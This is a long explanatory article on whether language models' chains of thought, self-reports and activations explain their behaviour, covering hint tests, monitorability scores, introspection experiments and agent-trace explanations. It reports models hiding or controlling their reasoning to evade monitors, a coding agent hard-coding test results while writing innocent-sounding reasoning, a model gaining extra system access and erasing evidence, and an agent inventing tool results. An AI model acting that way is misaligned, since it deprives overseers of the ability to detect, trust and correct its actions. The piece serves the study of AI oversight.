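Suppose the model switches to the hinted answer on 80 questions, and its written reasoning acknowledges the hint on 20 of them. The raw disclosure rate is 20/80, or 25%. But a model's answers vary between runs, so some would have changed without the hint. If repeated runs without the hint suggest that 10 of the 80 switches were chance, the hint caused only 70, and the corrected rate is 20/70, or about 29%. This assumes that none of the 20 acknowledgements came from chance switches. If two did, the rate would be 18/70, or about 26%.

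Turpin and colleagues published an early version of this test in 2023. According to the forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar questions that differed in some biasing feature, which affected the answers but which the chains of thought didn't mention. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises the result as models rationalising answers they had derived from superficial cues.

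Later work applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The best-known example is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). According to Zaman and Srivastava's *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Chen and colleagues concluded that the chain of thought is useful for noticing unwanted behaviour but that nobody should rely on it alone.

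Zaman and Srivastava ran the test themselves on three small models. They put the hint in a professor's opinion, in metadata that looked hidden, or in black squares that marked the suggested option. In every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the texts did not acknowledge the hint. With two larger models, including a reasoning model, the lowest rate of non-acknowledgement was 65%.

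Another language model judged whether each text acknowledged the hint, but its verdicts on individual texts were unreliable. Compared with the researchers' own labels, it found only 31% of the texts that acknowledged the hint, and only 36% of the texts it picked out actually did. These two kinds of error nearly cancel out in the overall rate. If the labelled sample is typical, a measured disclosure rate of 20% corresponds to a true rate of about 23%.

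### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful, so they don't think these results show that chains of thought are mostly unfaithful. A model's computation spreads over many parts of the network at once, so a short text has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava also tried several other tests on chains of thought that had failed the hint test.

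In one test, researchers replaced the model's written reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings with the small models, and in up to 72% with the larger ones, so the reasoning had mattered in those cases. In another test, they trained the model to forget individual steps of its reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the reasoning texts they could test contained a step that mattered by this measure.

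They also had the models generate many texts for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k texts would acknowledge the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one model got close to 90% with 16 texts, while the others stayed below 50%. The researchers take the increase as a sign that the models were leaving the hint out for brevity. But the measure rises with more attempts even if the model mentions the hint at random. If each text has a 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 texts is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, though someone who asks for an explanation normally gets only one text.

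Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions should increase similarly for every kind of hint, whereas in the small models extra texts hardly increased mentions of metadata or black squares. This isn't decisive either, because random mentions would also increase very little if a model almost never mentioned those hints.

Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect the answer. Let p(x, c) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading question x and chain of thought c. Adding the hint turns these into x_h and c_h. Then:

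direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is the change in the hinted answer's probability from adding the hint while keeping the model's original text. The indirect effect is the change from replacing the original text with the text the model wrote under the hint's influence, while leaving out the hint itself. For example, if the hinted answer has a 10% probability at first, 30% with only the hint added and 35% with only the new text, the direct effect is 20 percentage points and the indirect effect is 25.

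With the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the texts didn't mention the professor. The texts therefore helped produce the answers and weren't just rationalisations.

This is a convincing argument against dismissing chains of thought altogether, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants an explanation. The test keeps only cases in which the answer switched after the researchers added the hint, so apart from chance switches, the hint caused the switch. An explanation that omits the hint doesn't show why the model gave the new answer rather than the original one, even if everything else in it is accurate.

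For example, the agent that screened tenants might have ranked an applicant low because of its note about "possible debt problems", while its chain of thought discussed only her short employment history. That discussion might also have helped to lower her rank, but if she relied on it, she would try to correct her employment history instead of the note.

### Clues that need working out

The hints in these tests are usually so simple that a model can use them without writing anything, so METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It first repeated a hint test that Anthropic had run on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and got the same results within the margin of error. Then, partly because a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question, it switched to mathematics problems that had whole-number answers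 and that the models had failed to solve in ten attempts.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. In one, colleagues discuss a brainteaser by email, and one colleague mentions that adding four to its solution gives the answer. METR measured how often the models could work out the clues without written reasoning, to find out which clues required it.

METR studied 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without writing out steps. It found only three in which the written reasoning plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and those may have been labelling errors. This is strong evidence for the working-memory argument.

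However, METR accepted a text if it either acknowledged the clue or showed every major step of working it out. In METR's illustration, a model writes that it saw part of the calculation in a dream, then does the arithmetic from the clue. This meets METR's relaxed standard because it shows the steps, but the explanation is partly invented and conceals where the calculation came from. When METR required the text to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliable even on complex clues.

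METR also gave the texts to OpenAI's o3 model and asked it whether each run had used a clue, without showing it the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on trivial clues, even though the texts often didn't mention them. One possible reason is that a text looks suspicious when its mathematics doesn't lead to the answer.

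Those rates are good but would still produce many false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 used a clue, o3 would catch about 99 of them but also wrongly flag about 3,800 others. The experiment was also artificial in that METR wrote an unusual prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 normally ignored many of them.

### Influences nobody planted

The hint test works only for influences that researchers think of. In an open environment, an agent may respond to something nobody would have chosen as a hint, such as a phrase on a website or the layout of a room. A model could therefore pass every hint test in a laboratory and still omit from its written reasoning what influenced its behaviour in a real office.

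*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in models' answers to ordinary benchmark questions, without adding hints. One sign is contradictory answers. Suppose a model says yes when asked whether one bridge is longer than another, and yes again when the bridges are swapped. If it gives a different argument each time, something other than the bridges' lengths may be producing the answer. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

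*Lie to Me* (2026) mentions a similar result for three reasoning models, but that comparison used only one type of hint and one set of questions. Neither finding is a general measure of reasoning models' faithfulness.

Checking for contradictions suits open environments better because nobody has to name the hidden influence first. But it only shows that something is wrong, not what. It may also be hard to find two equivalent situations for an agent that has spent an hour using websites.

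### Measuring what a monitor can detect

Partly because faithfulness is hard to measure, many researchers now study monitorability, which is how well an observer can use the available evidence to detect something about a model's behaviour. The observer is usually a second language model, called a monitor. Written reasoning can be incomplete and still reveal that an agent cheated.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a set of tests for this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of one of the company's newest models, divides them into three types:

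- **Intervention:** researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether it changed the model's answer.
- **Process:** the task has only a few valid solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** the monitor has to detect something researchers can check in the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

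The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought generally made models easier to monitor. Monitors that could read this reasoning also did substantially better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. So the reasoning contains useful evidence, but these results don't show whether an ordinary user would find it.

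### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", an earlier OpenAI model. It adds that Astra is better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to avoid OpenAI's monitors in tests, Astra could sometimes do so.

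OpenAI qualifies this last finding by pointing out that it comes largely from such instructed tests. But the system card also reports a decline when nobody had asked Astra to hide anything:

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Only the chain of thought | Lower scores at most lengths, with a smaller gap for longer texts |
| Only actions and answers | Higher scores |
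| Everything | Lower scores at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row came from shorter texts. Astra more often wrote little or nothing, so the monitor had less evidence. In several tests the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. This is omission, and it fits the working-memory argument, because Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could.

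In two tests, the gap remained even for longer texts. One measured whether a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions. It did, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". Such a text could mislead a reader more than an empty one. Yet Astra's final answers in the same test acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a user who read only the answer might have received a better explanation.

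OpenAI also tested how well Astra could follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told Astra to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

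That shows the written reasoning need not contain any trace of how the model reached its answer, which weakens the case for trusting a chain of thought just because it comes before the answer. It doesn't show that Astra's ordinary reasoning is staged.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could use ordinary-looking text to hide reasoning it needed for a hard task. *GPT-6 Astra: the system card, alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the company's claims about this unjustified. Failing to find hidden reasoning is weaker evidence than showing that a model can't produce it.

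OpenAI emphasises that Astra also misbehaves less. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI identified this misbehaviour from the chain of thought, which its other tests had found to be less revealing in Astra. Some of the improvement could therefore be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. Tests based on the models' actions are better evidence that Astra misbehaves less. For example, Sol tried to get around an automated reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did.

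OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. It is investigating methods that include monitoring a model's internal activity.

### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Training can make written reasoning less useful as an explanation, even if everyone involved wants the opposite. Suppose a coding agent sometimes passes a test by hard-coding the expected result. It mentions this in its chain of thought, and the developers begin to penalise reasoning that mentions cheating. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. If the grader detects cheating only from the text, both changes earn the same reward. The agent may therefore keep cheating and give an innocent-sounding reason for its code.

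Rewarding a model's explanations for tidy logic or a confident tone makes them more plausible, but it makes them more faithful only if the grader can compare them with what produced the behaviour. Rewarding a driving model when its stated reason matches its movement has the same weakness.

Korbak and colleagues warn about rewarding the chain of thought directly, and also describe less obvious pressures on it. The same parts of a network may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that people like can also change its reasoning. A penalty for length may encourage the model to skip important steps. If people see the chain of thought when they rate an answer, they may reward reasoning that sounds good, even if the training system never grades the reasoning separately.

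A model's written reasoning may become less reliable as an explanation of its behaviour even if training doesn't reward the text directly. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, yet the model's control over it increased during reinforcement learning. The company hasn't established why, but the increase coincided with Astra's growing ability to work without written reasoning.

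Some direct training might still be worthwhile. Korbak and colleagues think supervising a model's reasoning could make the model safer, and that developers might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return. Researchers have also tried training models to admit when they exploit a flaw in a task. Zaman and Srivastava support the general aim but warn against rewarding models for mentioning artificial hints. A model could learn to mention such hints and still leave out the influences that matter in real use.

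The more a company presents the chain of thought to users as an explanation, the more reason it has to train that text to be polite, short and reassuring. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend for or against displaying the chain of thought, because users could report problems but the company might also feel pressure to make the reasoning look safe. A company could leave the original text alone and write a separate summary for users, but someone would then have to check that the summary matches the original.

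## Can a model report what is happening inside it?

A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it, and its answer to a direct question may be no more reliable. Suppose the colleague with the bandage asks the office robot why it tried the storeroom first. The answer its language model generates will probably mention the "Supplies" sign. The model could generate the same answer if the sign had had no effect, because it learned from a huge amount of text in which people explain their choices by mentioning things like signs.

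### Why shoppers preferred the stockings on the right

People's accounts of themselves have a similar problem. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study disguised as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by in a shop compared four pairs of nylon stockings, chose the best-quality pair and explained their choice. The pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position. When the researchers asked directly, almost everyone denied that position had mattered.

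Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, without observing the process that actually caused it. Such explanations are right when the real cause is obvious.

Another of their studies supports this more directly. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students whose copies left it out predicted it would have almost the same effect, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

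The researchers admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the studies don't show how often people misjudge their reasons in general. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) point out in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that the article was cited very widely but no research programme was continuing its experiments.

Comparing a model's self-report with an outsider's account is still a useful test. If another model could write the same report after reading only the transcript, the report is poor evidence that the first model has any access to its own workings.

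### What counts as introspection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a report to demonstrate introspection:

- **Accuracy.** The report must correctly describe the model's internal state.
- **Grounding.** The report must depend causally on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model can accurately call itself a transformer just because its developers trained it to.
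- **Internality.** The influence must not pass through text the model has already written. If the robot's model reads "I should check the storeroom" in its own notes, it can report that intention without any introspection.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model must register the state as its own before describing it. If researchers push a model towards saying "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may answer "love" only because that word has become more likely.

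These conditions are much stricter than Sheh and Monteath's use of "introspective", which also covers the rules that MYCIN printed. Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last condition.

### Injecting a concept

To check a report about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey therefore created one by changing the model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes at each layer as it processes text. This method, concept injection, works as follows:

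1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word, such as "dust", and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents dust.
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. Add the dust pattern to the activations at one layer while the model processes this question and writes its answer.
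4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought and identifies it, and if the model reports the thought before mentioning the word.

A model that writes about an injected concept before reporting it could have inferred the concept from its own text. In one trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and only then claimed to notice an injected thought.

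Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials, but only at the most effective injection layer and strength. Weak injections often went undetected, while strong ones could overwhelm the model. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it reported seeing a speck of dust. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials with no injection, although the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

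Lindsey also tested several less interesting explanations:

- The patterns might simply make the model say yes. But when Lindsey injected them during unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, it didn't say yes more often.
- Any disturbance might work equally well. But random patterns led the model to report an injected thought in only 9 of 100 trials, even at about four times the usual strength.
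- The model might claim to detect a thought because it wanted an excuse to mention the concept. But when the instructions let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

These controls are good evidence that the reports depended on the injected state. However, the model did much worse when nobody had told it about injections. Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, and only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. A robot's user is unlikely to start by explaining which internal state to look for.

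Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can explain its actions. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation, and the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. Its account of its intentions therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state. A report that depends on an internal state can still give the wrong cause of an action, as it did here, because Lindsey had written the word.

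### Noticing a change without recognising it

Anthropic announced these results in October 2025 in *Signs of introspection in large language models*, and other researchers have since repeated the experiment on models whose internals anyone can inspect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could detect that something had changed even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. The models' wrong answers tended to be common words for concrete things.

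Lindsey had seen something similar in a version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals. When it reported a thought that nobody had injected, the thought was most often "apple" or "elephant". These models may detect a disturbance and then guess what it was about, much as the shoppers guessed why they liked a pair of stockings.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) used a stricter procedure, injecting the concept only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation. Two open models, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B, still showed signs of detecting it. But adding a document about introspection to the prompt helped Qwen-32B and reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. An ability that depends this much on the prompt isn't a reliable way to find out why a robot did something.

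A model's ability to detect injected concepts also depends on its training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports that open models detected them at modest rates, with no false alarms across several prompts and dialogue formats. The ability was absent in base models, which have learned only to continue text, and emerged during the later training that turns them into assistants. Lindsey advised this project, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

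*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) summarises two objections to such experiments. One is that the injection may push a model towards answering yes. Lindsey's control is decent evidence against this for Opus 4.1 but doesn't rule it out for other models. A general tendency to say yes also wouldn't explain how a model names the right concept.

The other, stronger objection is that a model may detect that something is odd without being able to tell that the oddity is inside it, since models can't reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a change to their input. A robot, for example, might report a problem without being able to tell whether it was in its camera or its own processing. Lindsey found some evidence against this objection, because the Claude models could often name an injected concept and still copy out the sentence they were reading when Lindsey injected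 it.

Even perfect scores on these tests would show only that a model can report which concept is active. The colleague wants to know whether the sign made the robot choose the storeroom, which depends on how an internal state affected its choice.

### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer questions closer to this one. They used existing research methods to supply the correct answers to three kinds of question:

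- **What does an internal feature respond to?** The answers were existing labels, which came from an automated method that looks for what activates each feature.
- **What happens if someone replaces part of the internal state?** The researchers ran the model on "Paris is the capital of" but substituted some activations from "Rome is the capital of". They recorded whether its answer changed, for example from France to Italy.
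- **What happens if someone removes part of the input?** They added hints such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and compared the model's answers with and without them.

The researchers left the original model unchanged and trained a copy to explain it, so this is self-explanation only in a loose sense. They also trained a different model on the same task. The table shows how often each trained model exactly predicted the result of an experiment on Qwen3-8B.

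| Model that explains Qwen3-8B | Replacing internal activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| A trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| A trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer actually changed in about half of cases. This result is consistent with the hint tests, in which models rarely acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning.

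The trained copy of Qwen explained Qwen better than Llama did, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the copy used information about its own internal processes. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would say without a hint largely by answering the question itself. Llama may have learned different facts and make different mistakes, so some of the copy's advantage could come from having the same knowledge as the original.

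The results for internal features also suggest that an explainer doesn't have to be the model it explains, but that it helps if the two represent information in a similar way. When explaining Llama-3.1-8B, its own trained copy scored 76.2 out of 100 for matching the feature labels. Two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, scored 77.0 and 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 74.1 at best, and Qwen3-8B reached 70.3.

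The Llama copy reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores when trained on about 1,000 features per layer, only 0.8% of the available data. However, a model trained on automated labels can learn their mistakes. As in the hint test, the hints covered only influences that researchers had planted. Li and colleagues say that people should always check such explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

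### Translating activations into text

Researchers can give a model's activations to a second model instead of asking the first model to explain itself. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about activations in ordinary English. In one test, another model had learned to help a user guess a secret word, "tree", without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the model's goal. Oracles trained on more varied tasks did better.

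An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that, because activations contain traces of the text the model is processing, the oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it. For example, it might recover the word "Supplies" from the robot's activations and conclude that the robot was following the sign. Anyone who read the robot's log could have made the same guess. To find out whether the oracle adds anything, researchers can compare its answers with those of an ordinary model given only the log.

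Oracles also need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. The first turns an activation, h, into a written description. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The researchers measure their success as

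FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E means the average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. This fraction of variance explained is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average, and 1 if they are perfect. Anthropic's systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions have helped researchers find a fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In the Russian case, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language.

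Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true. If a receptionist calls a visitor "the plumber", a colleague may find the right person even if the visitor is an electrician. Similarly, a description can contain enough information to recover an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. The objection is correct about the training, so evidence that the descriptions are true has to come from elsewhere.

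### How researchers catch false descriptions

The easiest errors to catch are false statements about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that if a passage mentions a historical dynasty, a description may name a king from that dynasty who doesn't appear in the passage. The general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, so the researchers pay more attention to themes. They also pay more attention to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, because these are more likely to be true. But a claim can also recur because the system makes the same mistake consistently, and rereading the text isn't enough to check a claim about the model's reasoning.

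A better check is to change the activation. When Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description of its activation suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own. About half the time, the model then ended with "mouse" or "house" instead. That is fairly good evidence that the activation contained a plan that affected the rhyme.

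Such experiments are less conclusive about beliefs. In another case, the researchers edited a description so that even numbers would earn a penalty instead of a reward, and the model's choices changed. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit may have worked like a new instruction. The result shows that the state can affect the model's choice, but not that the state was a belief about rewards.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the descriptions on tasks with known answers. In one task, a black square marked the correct option in 30 multiple-choice questions and a wrong option in the next. If Qwen3-8B answered that question incorrectly, the researchers removed the misleading square to see whether it had influenced the answer. Another model then had to determine the same thing from a description of Qwen's activations.

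Performance on this task stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and the researchers' changes to the method didn't help. They also cite Karvonen and others, who found that several activation-based methods, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. That would be a serious limitation, because an explanation has to identify what made a difference to the model's behaviour.

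Other results were more encouraging. Qwen was usually better at identifying a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, so the descriptions contained information it couldn't reliably report. The researchers also reduced false claims by briefly rewarding statements that another model could verify and penalising those it could refute. When they did this for too long, the descriptions became vague.

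### Which states can a model report?

Some internal states may be much easier to report than others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which looks for states that a model could readily put into words. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

This measures how a small change in the activations at a given layer and position affects the final layer at the same or a later position, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The researchers use it to derive a direction for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction generally makes the model more likely to produce the word, immediately or later. They call the set of states that combine a few of these directions the J-space.

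In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens showed "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They then split the patterns for many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a pattern's variance. Yet swapping this part moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size. When the researchers also stopped the remainder from affecting the J-space, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

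So a model can contain information in a form it can't report. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage that needed an adjective next. When the researchers had asked only for the next word, the model correctly produced an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When they had asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared in the lens while the model was reading the same passage. The model used the grammatical information both times, but made it reportable only when the question required it.

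This is a problem for explanations that people request afterwards. If decisions work the same way, the colleague's question could lead the robot to form a reason it can report, even though that reason played no part in its choice of corridor.

According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts. It matters more for complex reasoning. The robot's choice of a storeroom may be simple enough not to involve the J-space.

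The researchers defined the J-space by its connection to words, so its effect on what a model says isn't surprising. Its 6–7% share of the variance doesn't mean that a model can report only 6–7% of the information it holds. Unless researchers extend the lens, it works only for concepts that fit into one token, so it may miss reportable states that take a phrase to describe.

### Long tasks in open environments

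Most of these experiments use a single question, a short text or a word game. The closest evidence about agents comes from audits. In one case that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers rigged a tool, and the model ignored the tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. The written descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was relying on the remembered answer, and a separate method supported this interpretation.

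In a more worrying case that Bazzani and Mossing mention, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions presented this as an attempt to avoid detection. These cases show that the method can give investigators useful leads. But researchers selected the cases because they were interesting, so they don't show how often the descriptions miss misconduct or wrongly suggest it.

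Bazzani and Mossing also set Qwen clerical tasks that took several turns, such as checking the status of a record, and broke a tool it needed. They kept only the runs in which Qwen invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that Qwen had represented the result as fake. But the scores varied so much between training runs that they didn't use this test to compare versions of the method. Because every run they kept included an invented result, the test can't measure how often a description would wrongly suggest that an honest agent had made something up.

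Another obstacle is the number of tokens needed. If an agent's run contains 50,000 tokens and each description takes 100, describing every position would produce 5 million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of descriptions by averaging activations over longer stretches of text. This made invented results easier to detect, as long as the stretch wasn't longer than the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because the signs of it were concentrated in one place.

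None of these studies tests whether a model can correctly explain a whole run in an environment its designers didn't know. Researchers could test this by sending simulated versions of the office robot into unfamiliar buildings. After a run, they would ask both an explainer with access to the robot's activations and a model with only its log whether covering a sign would change the route. They would then cover the sign and repeat the run. If the explainer's predictions are no more accurate than the other model's, access to the activations hasn't helped it find out why the robot chose its route.

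## How can an agent's long run of actions be explained afterwards?

Most people who want to know why an agent did something can see its execution trace but not its activations, and the trace may be far too long to read. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that turns a trace into a step-by-step report and then into a short explanation for an ordinary user. Some of the traces, together with the instructions for explaining them, exceeded 250,000 tokens, roughly the length of two novels.

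### Checking what the agent had evidence for

The method works in five stages:

1. It converts the log into a standard sequence of steps and keeps what the agent wrote separate from what its tools returned.
2. A language model splits the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time.
3. For each step, a language model proposes whether the agent acted as if each requirement was settled, and whether there was evidence for it. The model must cite the part of the log that supports each claim.
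4. Ordinary code rejects claims with missing or unsuitable citations, then labels each requirement by fixed rules.
5. A language model puts the resulting report into plain English. Its instructions allow it to mention only what the report contains.

The label for requirement r at step t is

γₜ(r) = f(βₜ(r), εₜ^int(r), εₜ^ext(r))

where β is 1 if the agent's next action treats the requirement as settled, and 0 otherwise. The internal evidence, ε^int, is 1 if something the agent wrote supports the requirement, such as a note or the input to a tool. The external evidence, ε^ext, is 1 if something from the environment supports it, such as a search result.

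Suppose someone asks an agent to book a refundable flight to Oslo for less than €200. The agent's search returns a flight to Oslo for €180 but gives no refund terms. The agent writes "The price is within budget" and buys the ticket.

The agent treats all three requirements as settled when it buys the ticket. The search result supports the destination, and both the search result and the agent's note support the price. Nothing supports the claim that the ticket is refundable, so this requirement gets the label "ungrounded". The table shows how the agent could have received each of the eight labels for the refund requirement.

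| Acts as if settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | Finds refund terms, notes them and buys |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | Writes that the fare is refundable and buys, without having seen any terms |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | Finds refund terms and buys without comment |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Has found no terms and keeps looking |
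| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | Buys with no sign that the fare is refundable |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | Has written that the fare is refundable but keeps looking for terms |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | Has received refund terms but keeps looking for them |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | Has received and noted the terms but keeps looking for them |

The final explanation might tell the customer that the agent bought a €180 flight to Oslo without any evidence that the ticket was refundable. This explanation would be correct even if the ticket turned out to be refundable, because the method checks whether the agent had evidence for its actions, not whether the result was right.

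The "self grounded" label is a weak point. If the agent writes "this fare is refundable" without having seen the fare's terms, its own note counts as evidence, so the report classes its behaviour as consistent with the evidence. A careful reader could see that no outside source confirmed the note, but a customer who reads only the short explanation might not.

### How good were the explanations?

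Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces from agents that answered questions from the GAIA and HotpotQA benchmarks using tools such as web search and a calculator. Some traces came from agents that alternated between reasoning and using tools, some from agents that made a plan and revised it as they went, and the rest from TRAIL, a published collection of traces.

The researchers compared the full method with two simpler ones. In one, a language model wrote an explanation directly from the trace. In the other, the model filled in the whole report in a single pass, and the full method's final stage turned that report into an explanation. All three used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

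The full method produced an explanation for all 548 traces, while the direct approach failed to produce one for 99 of them (18%), even with 20 attempts per trace. Some of these failures happened because the trace was too long for the free Gemini plan the researchers used, so a model that accepts longer inputs might avoid them.

To check the reports, a person built a reference report for each of 32 traces. On average, the full method got 82% of the reference entries right, compared with 6% for reports that the model wrote in one go. The scoring was very strict, since an entry with the right status still counted as wrong if it cited the wrong evidence. The full method's score fell to 64% on the traces from TRAIL, which contain mostly the agent's reasoning and few explicit tool calls.

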